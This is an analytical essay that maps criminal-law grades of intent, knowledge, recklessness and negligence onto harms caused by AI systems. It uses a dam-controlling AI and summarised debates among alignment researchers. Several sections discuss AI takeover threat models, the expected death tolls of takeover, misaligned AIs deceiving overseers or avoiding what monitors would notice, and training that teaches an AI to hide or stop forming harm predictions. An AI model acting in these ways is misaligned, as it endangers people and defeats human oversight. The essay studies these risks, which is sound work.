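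This simple test covers too much. By Ashton's own account, the owner obliquely intends not to go shopping, which is harmless. The test also covers justified harm, such as the wound a surgeon is sure to make, which the law excuses on other grounds. The legal scholar J. C. Smith proposed an exception for a person trying to prevent the very harm he foresees. A father might throw his child from a burning house because the fire would otherwise kill the child, though he is sure the fall will cause serious injury. It would be strange to say that he intended the injury, because his purpose is to save the child from harm.

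### A bomb that may not go off

Ashton refers to success because of a second version of the story, in which the bomb is unreliable. One of the 2021 papers gives it a 1.5% chance of exploding, and the other allows any chance above zero. Suppose the owner knows that the bomb has a 30% chance of exploding and that an explosion is sure to kill everyone on board.

The chance that planting the bomb will kill the passengers is 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. That is far from practical certainty, so under the *Model Penal Code* the owner is reckless about their deaths. The result is similar under Lord Lane's direction, because death must be virtually certain "as a result of the defendant's actions". But the owner can collect the insurance only if the plane explodes, which would kill the passengers, so if his plan succeeds the chance of their deaths is 1.

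In 1993 the Law Commission proposed a definition for such cases, under which a person would intend a side effect if he knew it would follow "in the ordinary course of events" if he achieved his purpose. Under this definition, the bomb's unreliability makes no difference. Ashton also concludes that the owner obliquely intends murder whether or not the bomb explodes, and even if the police have sold him a fake, provided he believes it might work.

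The argument for this wording is consistency. If the owner had wanted the passengers dead, he would have been a purposeful killer even with a bomb that had only a 30% chance of going off, because purpose doesn't depend on the odds. It seems odd that, under the code's wording, he could get a lower grade by buying a less reliable bomb when he is sure that his success will kill them.

The argument against it is that the agent may be very unlikely to succeed. Suppose a woman buys a lottery ticket knowing that her brother, a recovering alcoholic, would drink himself to death if she won. Read literally, the 1993 wording means that she intends his death, although the ticket raises his risk by only about one in many millions. A court would have to excuse her by finding the risk justified, which is the question it would ask about recklessness anyway.

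Suppose an AI plans to seize control of the world's industry. The plan has a 30% chance of working and would kill everyone if it worked, though the AI doesn't want anybody dead. Under the code's wording the AI is reckless, assuming that nothing could justify the risk, and under the 1993 wording it acts knowingly. The expected death toll is 30% of humanity either way. But calling the AI reckless suggests that it is unsure whether people would survive its victory, when it is sure they wouldn't and is unsure only whether it will win.

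| Plan | Chance of deaths if the agent acts | Chance of deaths if it gets what it wants | Grade under the code's wording | Grade under the 1993 wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reliable bomb | About 100% | About 100% | Knowledge | Knowledge |
| A bomb that explodes 30% of the time | 30% | About 100% | Recklessness | Knowledge |
| An AI takeover with a 30% chance of working, which would kill everyone | 30% | About 100% | Recklessness | Knowledge |
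| An AI takeover with a 30% chance of working harmlessly, which would start a deadly war if it failed | 70% | 0% | Recklessness | Recklessness |

The last row shows a gap in the 1993 wording. Greenblatt points out that failed takeover attempts could also kill many people. Under the 1993 wording, a plan that kills only when it fails gets the lower grade even if it is more than twice as likely to kill. The wording therefore cannot replace an estimate of the overall risk, and anyone assessing the AI needs both probabilities.

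Persistence can also turn a reckless plan into a knowing one under the code's own wording. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. An AI committed to trying until it wins can therefore be nearly sure, before the first attempt, that its conduct will kill everyone. A court would have to look at the whole campaign rather than at one attempt.

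### Death through industrial expansion

The main AI counterpart of the aircraft bomb is industrial expansion after a takeover, which could leave the Earth unfit for people. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares answers the objection that the biosphere holds too little energy to be worth taking by arguing that an indifferent AI would harvest both the biosphere and the sun, as long as each yielded more energy than harvesting it used. Soares recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. Even if the AI left living things alone, they would freeze once it enclosed the sun to capture its energy.

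Christiano thinks that a climate ruined by rapid industry is a more plausible cause of death than the sun being enclosed. An AI capable of the engineering in either case would know that people would die, so if it went ahead, it would kill them knowingly.

Whether the AI would go ahead depends on how much it would lose by sparing people. In the notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimates that keeping people physically alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The delay matters more than the food and energy people would use, and the AIs would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Keeping people only as uploads, or digital copies of their minds, might mean giving up about a trillionth. Leaving the Earth undamaged would mean giving up more than keeping people alive on it, but probably still less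 than a billionth.

An AI that cared even slightly about human survival could therefore accept the delay. One reader of Greenblatt's notes illustrates this with invented values. Suppose the AI loses 1 unit for each person it kills and gains 1,000 for each star it can use. Killing eight billion people would then be as bad for it as losing eight million stars. Those stars are worth far more to it than the solar system but are a tiny part of the universe, so it would accept the delay.

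The slightness matters because the AI might do only the minimum. Greenblatt allows that it could boil the oceans and keep the survivors in a shelter. It would then have knowingly destroyed the biosphere without killing those people.

Such a small motive would probably do little to prevent deliberate killing. Suppose that killing most people would raise the AI's chance of taking over by one percentage point. Sparing them would then mean giving up 1% of everything it hoped to gain, which is ten million times as much as a billionth. An AI that wanted people dead would also need a reason to spare them that was stronger than that desire. Greenblatt thinks that large amounts of concern for people could prevent many deaths in both cases, but that a trace of concern is unlikely to do so.

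In a comment on Soares's essay, Christiano suggests that this contrast weakens as AIs become more powerful. He argues that even a moderately advanced civilisation could make humanity almost harmless to it with much less than a trillionth of its resources. If so, a very powerful AI would lose almost nothing by guarding people instead of killing them, and slight concern might be enough in that case too. The contrast applies mainly to weaker AIs that are still fighting for control.

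Greenblatt gives three exceptions in which slight concern would not prevent industrial deaths either:

- **Impatience.** If the AI values each year 10% less than the one before, a month's delay costs it nearly 1% of everything, millions of times more than a billionth. Greenblatt adds that impatient AIs are less likely to take over in the first place, because they would gain less from it and would be readier to make deals.
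- **A race.** If several AIs are expanding and cannot agree to slow down, one that pauses to protect people could lose a large share of the resources to its rivals.
- **Neglect.** The AI might be irrational or make a mistake, or it might never get round to something so unimportant to it. People and organisations are bad at acting on tiny priorities that have nothing to do with the rest of their work.

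The deaths still fall under knowledge in the first two cases, and in the third if the AI never gets round to it, because the AI is sure they will happen and lets them. If the AI made a mistake, they could fall under a lower grade, depending on what it believed.

### How likely an AI is to care slightly

Greenblatt estimates about an 85% chance that AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and about a 20% chance that one of the exceptions would defeat it. Together these give roughly a 70% chance (0.85 × 0.8) that slight concern exists and is enough. He then adjusts for AIs that care a lot or don't want to expand quickly, which lowers the chance of mass death from industry to the 25% in his overall forecast.

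The result depends mostly on the 85% figure. The reader who supplied the example about stars would put it at no more than 10–15%, partly because a training process good enough to make an AI value actual people would probably have prevented the takeover. Using 15% instead gives a 12% chance (0.15 × 0.8) that slight concern saves people. The chance that an expansion kills most of them, before the further adjustments, then rises from about a third to nearly nine in ten.

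Christiano sides with Greenblatt. He estimates that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing everyone. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more on protecting nature, honouring gods they doubt exist and treating fictional characters well. He argues that minds with messy preferences usually care a little about many things, and that an AI would have particular reasons to notice the civilisation that built it. Greenblatt also thinks that other powerful beings, such as aliens, might compensate the AI for sparing people.

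Soares answers that making an AI care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as the whole problem of aligning it. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care about something resembling people, but he expects it to build an improved imitation rather than keep the originals, just as humans who wanted to preserve nature might remake it so that wild animals no longer suffered. He also limits his claim to a completely indifferent AI, and Christiano doesn't dispute that such an AI would kill people. They mostly disagree about whether complete indifference is likely.

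Soares's imitation argument is the best reply to the claim that an AI would spare people because doing so takes few resources. A billionth of the universe is a small share, but the AI must want to use it for the people who are actually alive. Christiano's examples show that minds with spare resources care about many odd things, which makes some concern for humanity plausible, but they are weaker evidence that this concern would take a form people would find acceptable.

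### Whether people would let it happen

Greenblatt's scenario assumes that the AIs already hold effectively all power. John Clark Levin, who also writes about AI forecasts, doubts that mass death could happen so passively. He argues that people who saw the oceans starting to boil would resist desperately, and would either defeat the AI before it gained a decisive advantage or give it a reason to exterminate them.

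Levin thinks that purely incidental killing would require an AI to disempower everybody almost at once. The AI would also need to care about people just enough to take power non-lethally, even at some disadvantage to itself, but too little to mind killing billions afterwards. He compares the possible death tolls to those of airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. He expects about 89% of people to die if AIs take over, while Greenblatt expects 50%.

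His argument about resistance is convincing for a slow expansion that begins while people still have armies and power grids, but it is less convincing about the AI's motives. An AI that never cared about people might still take power without violence because that was the safest way, and Greenblatt notes that killing fewer people could help it keep human allies for a while. By the time the factories started to make the planet uninhabitable, people might have nothing left to fight with.

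Resistance would also change the grade of some deaths but not others. If an army attacks the AI's power stations and the AI destroys the army, the soldiers' deaths are instrumental and the AI causes them purposely. Farmers on another continent who starve when the climate fails are not in the AI's way, so their deaths remain incidental and the AI causes them knowingly. If the AI decides to kill everyone so that nobody can attack again, the farmers' deaths become instrumental too.

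## Recklessness: side effects the agent knows may happen

Dividing side effects into foreseen and unforeseen leaves no suitable category for a harm that the agent thinks may happen. In version (d) of the dam example, the AI opens the gates to save its turbines and puts the chance of flooding the town at 5%. If an agent foresees only what it is sure of, this AI did not foresee the flood and belongs with the one in (e), which never thought about the town. If an agent foresees whatever it thinks possible, the AI did foresee the flood, but then every driver foresees a fatal crash on the way to the shops.

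Lawyers deal with this case under recklessness, the default grade in the *Model Penal Code*. Simons thinks this default reflects the liberal idea that criminal guilt should depend on a conscious decision to do wrong. Among the states that borrowed from the code, he reports eleven with recklessness as the default and six with negligence.

The code's definition of recklessness has four parts. Some of it concerns what the person believed, and a court judges the rest.

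| Part of the definition | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Conscious disregard | The agent's own awareness settles it |
| Substantial | The agent must be aware of a risk that size, but a court decides what size is enough |
| Unjustifiable | A court, using the facts the agent knew |
| Gross deviation | A court, by comparison with a law-abiding person |

### What the agent has to be aware of

The wording leaves open whether a person must also realise that the risk is unjustifiable. Simons thinks the drafters' commentary makes it fairly clear that the person need not. In Simons's example, a speeding driver sees a pedestrian and tells his passenger that he can probably avoid the man, but that it's worth the risk. The driver is aware of a substantial risk, and his belief that it is worth taking is no defence. Likewise, an AI that values its turbines above the town could not excuse itself by pointing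 to its own values.

Overconfident people are harder to classify. Lawyers usually say that reckless people notice the risk and negligent people don't, but some people notice a risk and wrongly think it tiny. American courts have disagreed about them. In New York, a man put three knives and a hatchet into a victim's chest, believing that he could stop a person's heartbeat and then stab him without harming him. The state's highest court held that the jury should have had the option of convicting him of negligent homicide. An Arizona court cleared a youth of recklessness because he was sure he could ride a shopping cart on two wheels through a busy car park without hitting anything. But a Texas court upheld a conviction for reckless manslaughter after a contest to see whether the defendant could draw a loaded gun before the victim could flip open a knife. The judges seem to have thought it irrelevant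 whether the defendant considered the danger minimal.

Courts also have to decide how specific the awareness must be. A driver who runs a red light knows this is dangerous, but he may not know that anyone is crossing. In a Colorado case, a drunk driver hit a car with children in it, and the court found him reckless towards them because he had disregarded the risk that any car on the road might contain children. Simons warns that this reasoning could turn most negligence into recklessness, because nearly everyone who drives while talking on the phone knows in general that distraction causes accidents. By the court's reasoning, the AI in (e) would be reckless if it knew that towns often lie below dams, although it never considered this valley.

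One possible test is whether the person would have recognised the risk if he had thought about it for a moment. Simons sees its appeal, since people who shove each other in an argument rarely think about injuries, but he worries that it would blur the line between noticing a risk and having a duty to notice it. Uncertainty about the size of a risk is easier to deal with. An agent that knows it has little idea how dangerous its plan is, and realises that the danger could well be large, can reasonably count as aware of a substantial risk. Otherwise an AI could avoid counting as reckless by never estimating the risk.

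### What a court judges for itself

Whether a risk is justifiable depends on how likely the harm is, how bad it would be and what the agent hopes to gain. *Prohibited Risks and Culpable Disregard or Inattentiveness* (Robinson, 2003) gives the example of dynamiting, which may be justified to clear the ground for a hospital but not to entertain an explosives club. Even if the builder and the club members are equally aware of the danger, only the club members are reckless. Taking a risk that was not quite worth it may still not be reckless, because recklessness requires a gross deviation from acceptable conduct.

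The court makes this judgement from the "circumstances known to him". It needs a viewpoint with limited knowledge because, as Robinson points out, an observer who knew everything would see no risks, only harms that will happen and harms that won't. The court can still estimate the probability itself from those circumstances. If the dam's instruments show a pattern of rain that has flooded the town in four storms out of ten, the risk does not become acceptable because the AI misread those figures as 5%, although the mistake affects how much risk it was aware of. Jurors are prone to the opposite error, since experiments show that people overestimate how likely a harm was once it has happened.

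Ashton thinks programmers will find it harder to prevent an algorithm from being reckless than from intending harm. They would have to give the system a ranking of how bad different outcomes are, and an acceptable probability for each, taken from an outside standard that may change. A court has an easier task in one respect, because it doesn't have to establish what the algorithm was aiming at.

### Why a fixed percentage would not work

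Ashton objects to the simple rule a legislature might want, which would call any risk above, say, 5% substantial, because a 0.5% chance of breaking a window is very different from a 0.5% chance of killing someone. If the window costs $200, the expected loss is 0.005 × $200, or $1. If a government values a life at $10 million when it chooses safety measures, the expected loss from the second risk is $50,000. Very few activities justify that risk, though a child's ball game is enough to justify the risk to the window.

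The Colorado Supreme Court made a similar point in 2000 about a revolver with a bullet in one of its six chambers. Anyone who points it at another person's head and pulls the trigger takes a substantial risk of killing, though the chance of death is no more than one in six. The judges added that a fairly high chance of a very minor harm would probably not count as a substantial risk.

Simons finds two ways to read "substantial" in the code, and the commentary gives some support to both. The word could set a fixed minimum risk, whatever the harm and however bad the reason for risking it, or a minimum that falls as the harm gets worse or the excuse gets weaker. A fixed minimum would protect somebody who forced strangers to play Russian roulette with a thousand-chamber gun from a finding of recklessness. It would be an even worse test for an AI that accepted a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone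 on Earth, which amounts to about 800,000 expected deaths.

His tentative solution is to drop the word "substantial". A person would then be reckless if he consciously disregarded an unjustifiable risk of any size, provided this was a gross deviation from law-abiding conduct. The definition would be less precise and leave more for juries to decide, but overconfident people could no longer avoid being found reckless simply because they thought the danger small. The words "unjustifiable" and "gross" would still protect ordinary drivers. The case for dropping "substantial" is even stronger for AI systems that routinely calculate small probabilities and may act on a vast scale.

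Robinson instead objects that the definition mixes two questions: which risks people may not create, and whether a particular person deserves blame for ignoring one. If a jury acquits a driver, other drivers cannot tell whether his driving was acceptable or whether the jury excused him because of what he knew. Robinson would therefore define "prohibited risk" separately, as a substantial and unjustified risk that a reasonable person would not create. Recklessness would mean consciously disregarding "a risk" in a grossly unacceptable way, and manslaughter would require both recklessness and a prohibited risk. He and Simons would both take "substantial" out of the mental state, but Robinson would keep it in the rule about conduct.

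Robinson's example of a school shows the difference. The speed limit there is 30 miles per hour when children are in the playground and 50 when they are indoors. A driver goes past at 50, believing the children are outside. In fact they are indoors, but he hits and kills a truant. Under the code he is guilty of reckless manslaughter, although he was driving at a legal speed. Robinson would convict him of an attempt at most, because the driver created no prohibited risk.

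An AI that gambles with a simulated town it believes to be real is in the same position as this driver. Safety testers have good reason to use the code's approach, because they want to know what the AI would do to a real town. Robinson's approach is more useful for working out how much danger the AI actually caused.

### Small risks taken many times

Judging each action separately can also hide the danger. Suppose an AI drives delivery vans and runs red lights when it is late, with a 0.1% chance of killing somebody each time. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one death over *n* red lights is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which approaches 1 as *n* grows.

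| Red lights run | Chance of at least one death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 5 |

The AI is reckless at any single light, since no parcel is worth that risk. Over 5,000 lights it is practically certain that somebody will die, which seems to amount to knowledge. The code's text could support this argument, because section 1.13(5) defines "conduct" to include, "where relevant, a series of acts". But the same argument would make airlines, hospitals and construction companies knowing killers, since they can all be sure that their work will eventually kill someone.

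In a 2012 article, Simons called this "statistical knowledge". He found it hard to say what ethically separates such a company from a person who knowingly harms a particular individual, but he defended the distinction. He argued that many small risks do not by themselves add up to the special blame that comes with being sure that one act will cause harm. On this view, the AI has acted recklessly 5,000 times but has not killed knowingly.

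The definitions also support his view, because justification is part of the test for recklessness but not for knowledge. An ambulance service that takes only justified risks is blameless on every trip. If a court added the trips together and treated the combined risk as knowledge, the service would need a separate defence, such as having chosen the lesser evil, even though it had acted properly.

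But the total still matters when deciding which precautions are reasonable. Suppose a $1 million sensor would halve the risk at each light. For a single light, it would prevent 0.0005 deaths, too few to justify the price. For 5,000 lights, it would prevent 2.5 deaths at $400,000 each, which is well worth paying if a life is valued at $10 million. So an agent that expects to take a risk thousands of times can be reckless for leaving out a precaution that a person taking the risk once could reasonably skip.

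An AI can reach these numbers quickly because its developers can run thousands of copies at once. Each copy may be aware only of its own 0.1% risk, while a system that coordinates the copies, or the company that runs them, can see the total. Whether that total amounts to near certainty depends on why the AI makes mistakes. If a sensor fails at random at one light in a thousand, some deaths are almost certain. If there is a 0.1% chance that all the copies share a false belief that makes every crossing deadly, there will probably be no deaths, but there could be 5,000. The expected number is five either way. With the shared false belief, repeating the crossing doesn't bring the agent closer to knowing that someone will die, though far more people could.

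The AI that keeps trying to take over the world until it succeeds differs from the van driver because its attempts belong to a single plan, and it is sure that success would kill everyone. Someone who calls that plan as a whole knowing doesn't have to say the same about an airline.

### Choosing not to know

An agent can also keep its estimate of a risk low by avoiding the evidence. Lawyers call this wilful blindness, and judges instruct jurors about it with what is known as the ostrich instruction. In Simons's example, a woman agrees to carry a suspicious package from a known drug supplier for a large fee. If she deliberately doesn't look inside, many courts will treat her as though she knew it contained drugs.

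Section 2.02(7) is narrower, because it requires more than suspicion. Simons thinks its exception for people who actually believe the opposite makes little sense if a "high" probability means more than 50%. Nobody can think a package probably contains drugs and also believe it doesn't. The drafters also left out why the person is ignorant, which is the point of the doctrine.

Ashton thinks an algorithm could conceivably misjudge probabilities to avoid counting as intending a crime. Suppose engineers penalise the dam's AI in training whenever it opens the gates after predicting a flood. They want it to keep the gates shut, but it might learn to stop consulting the map of the valley. Section 2.02(7) would treat the AI as knowing that people live downstream only if it was still aware of a high probability that they do. Even then, the section covers only existing facts. The flood is a result,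 and the code requires practical certainty for knowledge of results.

Some legal scholars would limit wilful blindness to people who would have done the same thing had they known the truth. That test suits the dam case better. If the AI would have opened the gates even after seeing the map, its ignorance made no difference to the town, and there is little reason to judge it more leniently for not looking. If seeing the map would have stopped it, the fault lies in how it gathers information, and engineers could correct that by making it look.

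### Extreme indifference to human life

Murder under the code normally requires purpose or knowledge, but it also includes reckless killings that show "extreme indifference to the value of human life". Somebody who fires a gun into an occupied house and kills someone may be guilty of murder even if they hoped to miss everyone. The drafters wrote in their commentary that the line could not be made any clearer. Jurors have to decide whether the recklessness can "fairly be assimilated to purpose or knowledge".

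The phrase might have a more exact meaning for an AI with definite values. Suppose opening the gates would save turbines worth 10 units to the AI, but could cause a flood that would drown 200 people. One AI counts each death as a loss of half a unit. At a 5% chance of a flood, it expects to lose 0.05 × 200 × 0.5 = 5 units, so it opens the gates. If the flood were certain, the loss would be 100 units and it would keep them shut. A second AI gives the deaths no weight and opens the gates in both cases. Assuming the risk is unjustifiable, both are reckless at 5%, but only the second would also have drowned the town knowingly. German lawyers use a related test of whether a person accepted the harm he thought possible.

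However, both AIs did the same thing on the night. Simons warns that punishing indifference can turn into punishing bad character, and imagines a driver who carelessly runs over a child and then laughs. The laughter is despicable, but it didn't cause the accident. A court should be just as careful about convicting an AI, or anyone else, of murder because of what it would have done if harm had been more likely. But what the AI would do in that case is the most important thing to know when predicting its future behaviour, because the next storm may make a flood certain.

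### Back to version (d)

Whether the AI in (d) is reckless depends mostly on facts other than the 5% risk. With 200 people at risk, the expected death toll from opening the gates is ten. If the turbines cost $50 million to replace and nothing else depends on them, the AI has risked the equivalent of $100 million in lives to save $50 million, and a court could well find that reckless. If losing the turbines would cut off power to hospitals and kill forty people, opening the gates is the better choice, and the AI is blameless even if the flood comes.

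The AI's other options also matter. In 1999 New York's highest court cleared an employer of reckless endangerment because he had consulted city officials and warned his workers away from a dangerous water pipe, and so had not disregarded the risk. If the AI sounds a siren and waits for the town to empty, it has a similar defense. If it had time to sound the siren and didn't, saving the hospitals is a poor excuse, because it could have saved them at a much lower risk to the town.

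Finally, the AI may face the same choice again. If it follows the same rule in sixty storms, the chance of at least one flood is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. Judging each decision separately is harder to justify here than it was for the vans, because the dam endangers the same 200 people every time and the AI knows where they live. The vans' victims could be anyone in a large city.

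## Negligence and accident: side effects the agent did not foresee

In version (e) of the dam example, the AI opens the gates to save its turbines and never checks what lies downstream. It has no belief about the town, so examining its predictions would not reveal the fault. A court would have to ask what a reasonable operator in its place would have thought of.

Purpose, knowledge and recklessness each require some state of mind, while negligence requires the lack of one and a failure to meet an external standard. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020) compares several legal systems and reports that English and American lawyers disagree about whether negligence is a guilty state of mind. Criminal law usually punishes negligence only when it is gross and a statute expressly makes it a crime.

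Two agents with the same thoughts can therefore deserve different verdicts. The AI in (e) is probably negligent if the town is on every map of the valley, but the flood is probably an accident if squatters put up the first tents an hour before the storm.

### How much care is enough

The classic English case is *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837). Menlove built a haystack at the edge of his land, and his neighbour warned him repeatedly that it might catch fire. He replied that he would chance it and built a chimney through the stack. The stack caught fire and burned down the neighbour's property. Menlove's lawyers argued that he was not intelligent enough to see the danger, but the court held him to the standard of a man of ordinary prudence. *The Reasonable Computer* (Abbott, 2018) quotes the court's reason, which was that if each person's own judgement set the standard, liability would be "as variable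 as the length of the foot of each individual".

A Minnesota case from 1919 is a clearer example than Menlove, where the defendant heard a warning and took the risk anyway, which looks reckless. A 77-year-old driver with poor sight and hearing ran over a seven-year-old boy, and the court held the driver liable because a reasonable driver could have stopped. Abbott concludes that for people of below-average ability, negligence works almost like liability without fault. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes defended this in 1881, arguing that a clumsy man's "slips are no less troublesome to his neighbors" than a careless man's.

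Those were claims for compensation. Criminal law is more lenient towards agents who lack the ability to avoid harm, because gross negligence, as Erdélyi and Erdélyi describe it, requires both an obvious risk of substantial harm and an agent able to take precautions.

American judges sometimes express the test for compensation as a formula. A person is negligent if *P* × *L* > *B*, where *P* is the probability of the harm, *L* is the size of the loss and *B* is the burden of preventing it. Suppose that people live in one in ten valleys below dams like this one, and that opening the gates would flood the valley 5% of the time. The chance of a deadly flood is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5%. If 200 people would drown and a life is worth $10 million, the expected loss is 0.005 × $2 billion, or $10 million. Reading a map that is already in the AI's files takes almost no effort, so failing to read it is negligent.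 The AI in (e) never made an estimate, so the probability has to be the one a reasonable operator would have reached.

Erdélyi and Erdélyi propose changing the negligence formula for AI systems to *P* × *L* > *B* + *U*, where *U* is the economic and social benefit of AI innovation, because they worry that liability will discourage useful technology. But if the AI's general benefits were worth $20 million at this dam, the new formula would excuse the AI for not reading a free map, since the expected loss of $10 million is less than $20 million. It would do so even though reading the map would not reduce those benefits. A benefit should count only if the precaution would reduce it, and *B* can already include that loss.

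### Harm that a reasonable agent would not foresee

Harms that even a careful agent would not have foreseen fall below negligence, and courts have had to decide how precisely a harm must be foreseeable for the agent to be liable. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) describes a 1949 American case in which a company had a young man clean its coin-operated machines with gasoline in a room with a lit gas heater. A gasoline-soaked rat ran out of a machine, caught fire at the heater and ran back inside, and the machine exploded. Nobody could have predicted the rat, but the court still held the company liable because an explosion was a foreseeable kind of accident.

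If logs jam under a bridge and send the water into a town along a disused canal, an AI that opened the dam without checking downstream is still negligent, because flooding is the obvious danger of opening a dam. If the water instead drains through an unknown cave and drowns a village in the next valley, the deaths are a blameless accident, because no reasonable operator would have thought to look there.

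The result depends on how broadly the court describes the kind of harm. "Flooding below the dam" excludes the village, while "flooding somewhere" includes it. Rane uses a very broad description when arguing that erratic behaviour is a foreseeable risk of AI models, so people who deploy them must take reasonable precautions whatever form the disaster takes. That is a good argument about the people who deploy AI, but applied to the AI's own conduct, it would turn almost every accident into negligence.

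Erdélyi and Erdélyi think some failures of neural networks may be impossible to foresee in the sense the law requires. In one experiment, researchers altered a photograph of a school bus in ways people could not see, and a classifier labelled it an ostrich. An engineer can expect a classifier to make some strange mistakes without being able to predict that one, while the classifier cannot foresee any of its mistakes. A harm can therefore be an accident on the AI's part and still involve negligence by its developer. According to Lawfare, the usual legal standard for developers is reasonable care.

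The four grades do not cover every harm an AI might cause. A forecaster who classed every unforeseen death as negligence would blame some systems for deaths that no amount of care would have prevented.

### Four reasons for missing the flood

An AI might fail to foresee the flood in (e) because it lacked the ability or the information, because it never considered the question, or because its training discouraged it from predicting floods.

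Suppose first that the dam's controller learned by trial and error to turn readings of water level and turbine speed into gate positions. Ashton points out that such "model-free" systems have played games better than any human without explicitly predicting the results of their actions. This controller could not use a map even if it had one. It did nothing wrong by the standard of its own abilities, but it is negligent by the standard the court applied to Menlove, because an ordinary operator would have looked at a map. A criminal court that required the defendant to have been able to take precautions would have to acquit it.

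A more capable AI might check a map before every release of water, but the map might have been drawn before the town was built. Erdélyi and Erdélyi describe a small-scale version of this problem. Researchers trained a classifier on ten photographs of wolves, all with snow in the background, and ten of huskies, none with snow. It mistook huskies in snow for wolves, and nothing in those twenty pictures could have taught it to ignore the snow. Unlike the classifier, an AI that plans the releases can notice that its map is old and ask somebody. Whether it should have asked depends on how much effort asking would have taken and how likely it was that the valley had changed. If a reasonable operator would have trusted the map, the flood is an accident.

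In the clearest case of negligence, an AI opens a dam to save the turbines without considering who lives downstream. It has a current map that it can read, and it would have predicted the flood immediately if an engineer had asked. A careful person would have checked the map, and the AI itself would have done so on another occasion. No agent can consider every possible side effect of opening a dam, such as disturbing fish or loosening a bridge. The AI is at fault only because it was worth asking whether anyone lived downstream.

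Training could also discourage the AI from representing the harm. Penalising it for opening the gates after predicting a flood might teach it wilful blindness, as with the AI that stops consulting its map. Or it might keep predicting floods but stop mentioning them, in which case it still causes them knowingly. Training could also gradually remove the prediction itself, until nothing in the system represents people downstream when it plans a release. The AI would then be unaware of any risk, so it could be at most negligent.

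That grade seems lenient for an AI that is ignorant only because knowing lowered its score, but the AI may never have decided to be ignorant. The training process removed the prediction, much as it might remove a wasteful movement from a robot's walk. Calling the AI reckless would attribute an awareness it never had. An investigator would do better to grade the flood as negligence and record the cause, because each cause has a different remedy. A new map would have helped only the AI with the old map, and a question from an engineer might have been enough for the inattentive AI. The others needed a different controller or different training.

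### The Hawaii chaff flower

Some AI researchers think a powerful system could wipe out humanity through the same kind of inattention. In *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022) compares humanity to the Hawaii chaff flower, which people drove to extinction without planning to. They were building things nearby and probably weren't thinking much about the plant. Wentworth guesses that more than 99% of human-caused extinctions are side effects like this.

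An AI might likewise make some huge change to the environment that kills people, such as removing the oxygen because it rusts metal. Wentworth's main concern is safety plans that rely on reading an AI's thoughts. An overseer who could read every thought would find no plan to kill anybody, and would have to work out the consequences of the AI's actions independently. In legal terms, reading an AI's thoughts could reveal purpose, knowledge or recklessness, which all involve awareness of the harm or its risk, but not negligence, which involves no thought of the harm.

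Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replied that the post seemed to mix up two claims. He mostly agrees that an AI would kill people because they were in its way, rather than out of malice. But he doubts that an AI would gain power merely as a side effect of doing something else, because people don't want an AI to seize power and will watch for signs of it. If they fail to notice, he thinks the most likely explanation is that the AI worked out what they would notice and avoided it. He accepts that a sufficiently powerful AI could ignore human resistance, as somebody building a house can ignore the ants, but he thinks this is a much less likely route to disaster.

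Wentworth answered that AI will be powerful enough to defeat people without thinking about them, and that the bar for this isn't very high. He imagined a political dispute with a few dozen much less able opponents. They might organise a small protest, probably in the wrong place, while he found the one or two officials who matter and persuaded them. He could win without giving the protesters any thought.

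Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that an AI running on computers that people control has to reject many easy plans, such as asking for more resources, because they would reveal that it was misaligned. If it rejects them because people would turn it off, it is already thinking about how to deceive them. It might have habits that keep such plans from occurring to it, but then something in its training must have selected for those habits, and an overseer might notice that.

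Two other commenters argued that a capable planner would keep track of people in any case. Kaj Sotala thought it would be very odd for a superintelligence to choose a plan for taking over the world without considering humans, who have so much influence on it and are a potential resource. Donald Hobson expected that an AI planning to remove the oxygen would list human extinction among the side effects. No physical system can track every consequence, but a smart one would track those that might be important.

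Wentworth's full reply to Hobson was "Lazy data structures," a programming technique in which a computer works out a value only when something needs it. Similarly, an AI could know enough about human biology to predict the deaths but never make the prediction, because no step of its plan depends on the answer. Hobson objected that the AI would have to consider how human extinction might affect its goals before it could conclude that the answer didn't matter, unless it had some very general rule of thumb that covered the case.

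The replies are stronger for the period when people can still stop the AI. The chaff flower could not switch off the builders, so they lost nothing by ignoring it. An AI that ignores the people with access to its power supply is likely to fail. Wentworth's argument is more plausible after the AI has won, because people no longer affect its plans. But by then it will have spent some time predicting what people do, and it would be strange if a system that understood them well enough to defeat them did not realise that they need oxygen. If it did realise this, it would be killing them knowingly. Yudkowsky and Soares reach a similar view when they rule out an AI that never realises people would object.

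A weaker system that people trust with dangerous equipment could kill through inattention much more easily, because it already has control and doesn't have to outwit anybody.

Shlegeris also suggested asking the AI, every five minutes if necessary, whether people would be happy with the results of its plan. He thought many misaligned AIs could answer correctly well before they were powerful enough to kill everyone, so a wrong answer would probably be deliberate. Wentworth doubted that the answer would reflect what the AI knew. The obvious example in 2022 was GPT-3, a language model that continued whatever text it received. It would produce a likely answer without using its own predictions of the plan's results, and people would deceive themselves by trusting it. Shlegeris agreed about GPT-3 but thought a system trained to do well on harder tasks would have to think about deception before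 it could be dangerous.

Another commenter, William_S, proposed training an AI to criticise a plan and rewarding it when the criticism convinces people that they would dislike the results. This could address inattention by making a system look for harms that the planner had no reason to consider. It would still miss harms that the critic cannot predict, and William_S admitted that a critic might also make good plans look bad.

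### A scale much like the law's

In the same discussion, Leo Gao, posting as leogao, sorted the ways an AI might cause human extinction. The list comes close to the legal scale, though Gao did not use the Model Penal Code.

| Gao's category | What happens | Nearest legal grade |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | The AI causes extinction because this helps it, for example by preventing a shutdown | Purpose |
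| Realised but disregarded | Extinction is a side effect that the AI knows about and doesn't care about | Knowledge |
| Negligent | The AI doesn't realise what will happen but could have worked it out | Negligence |
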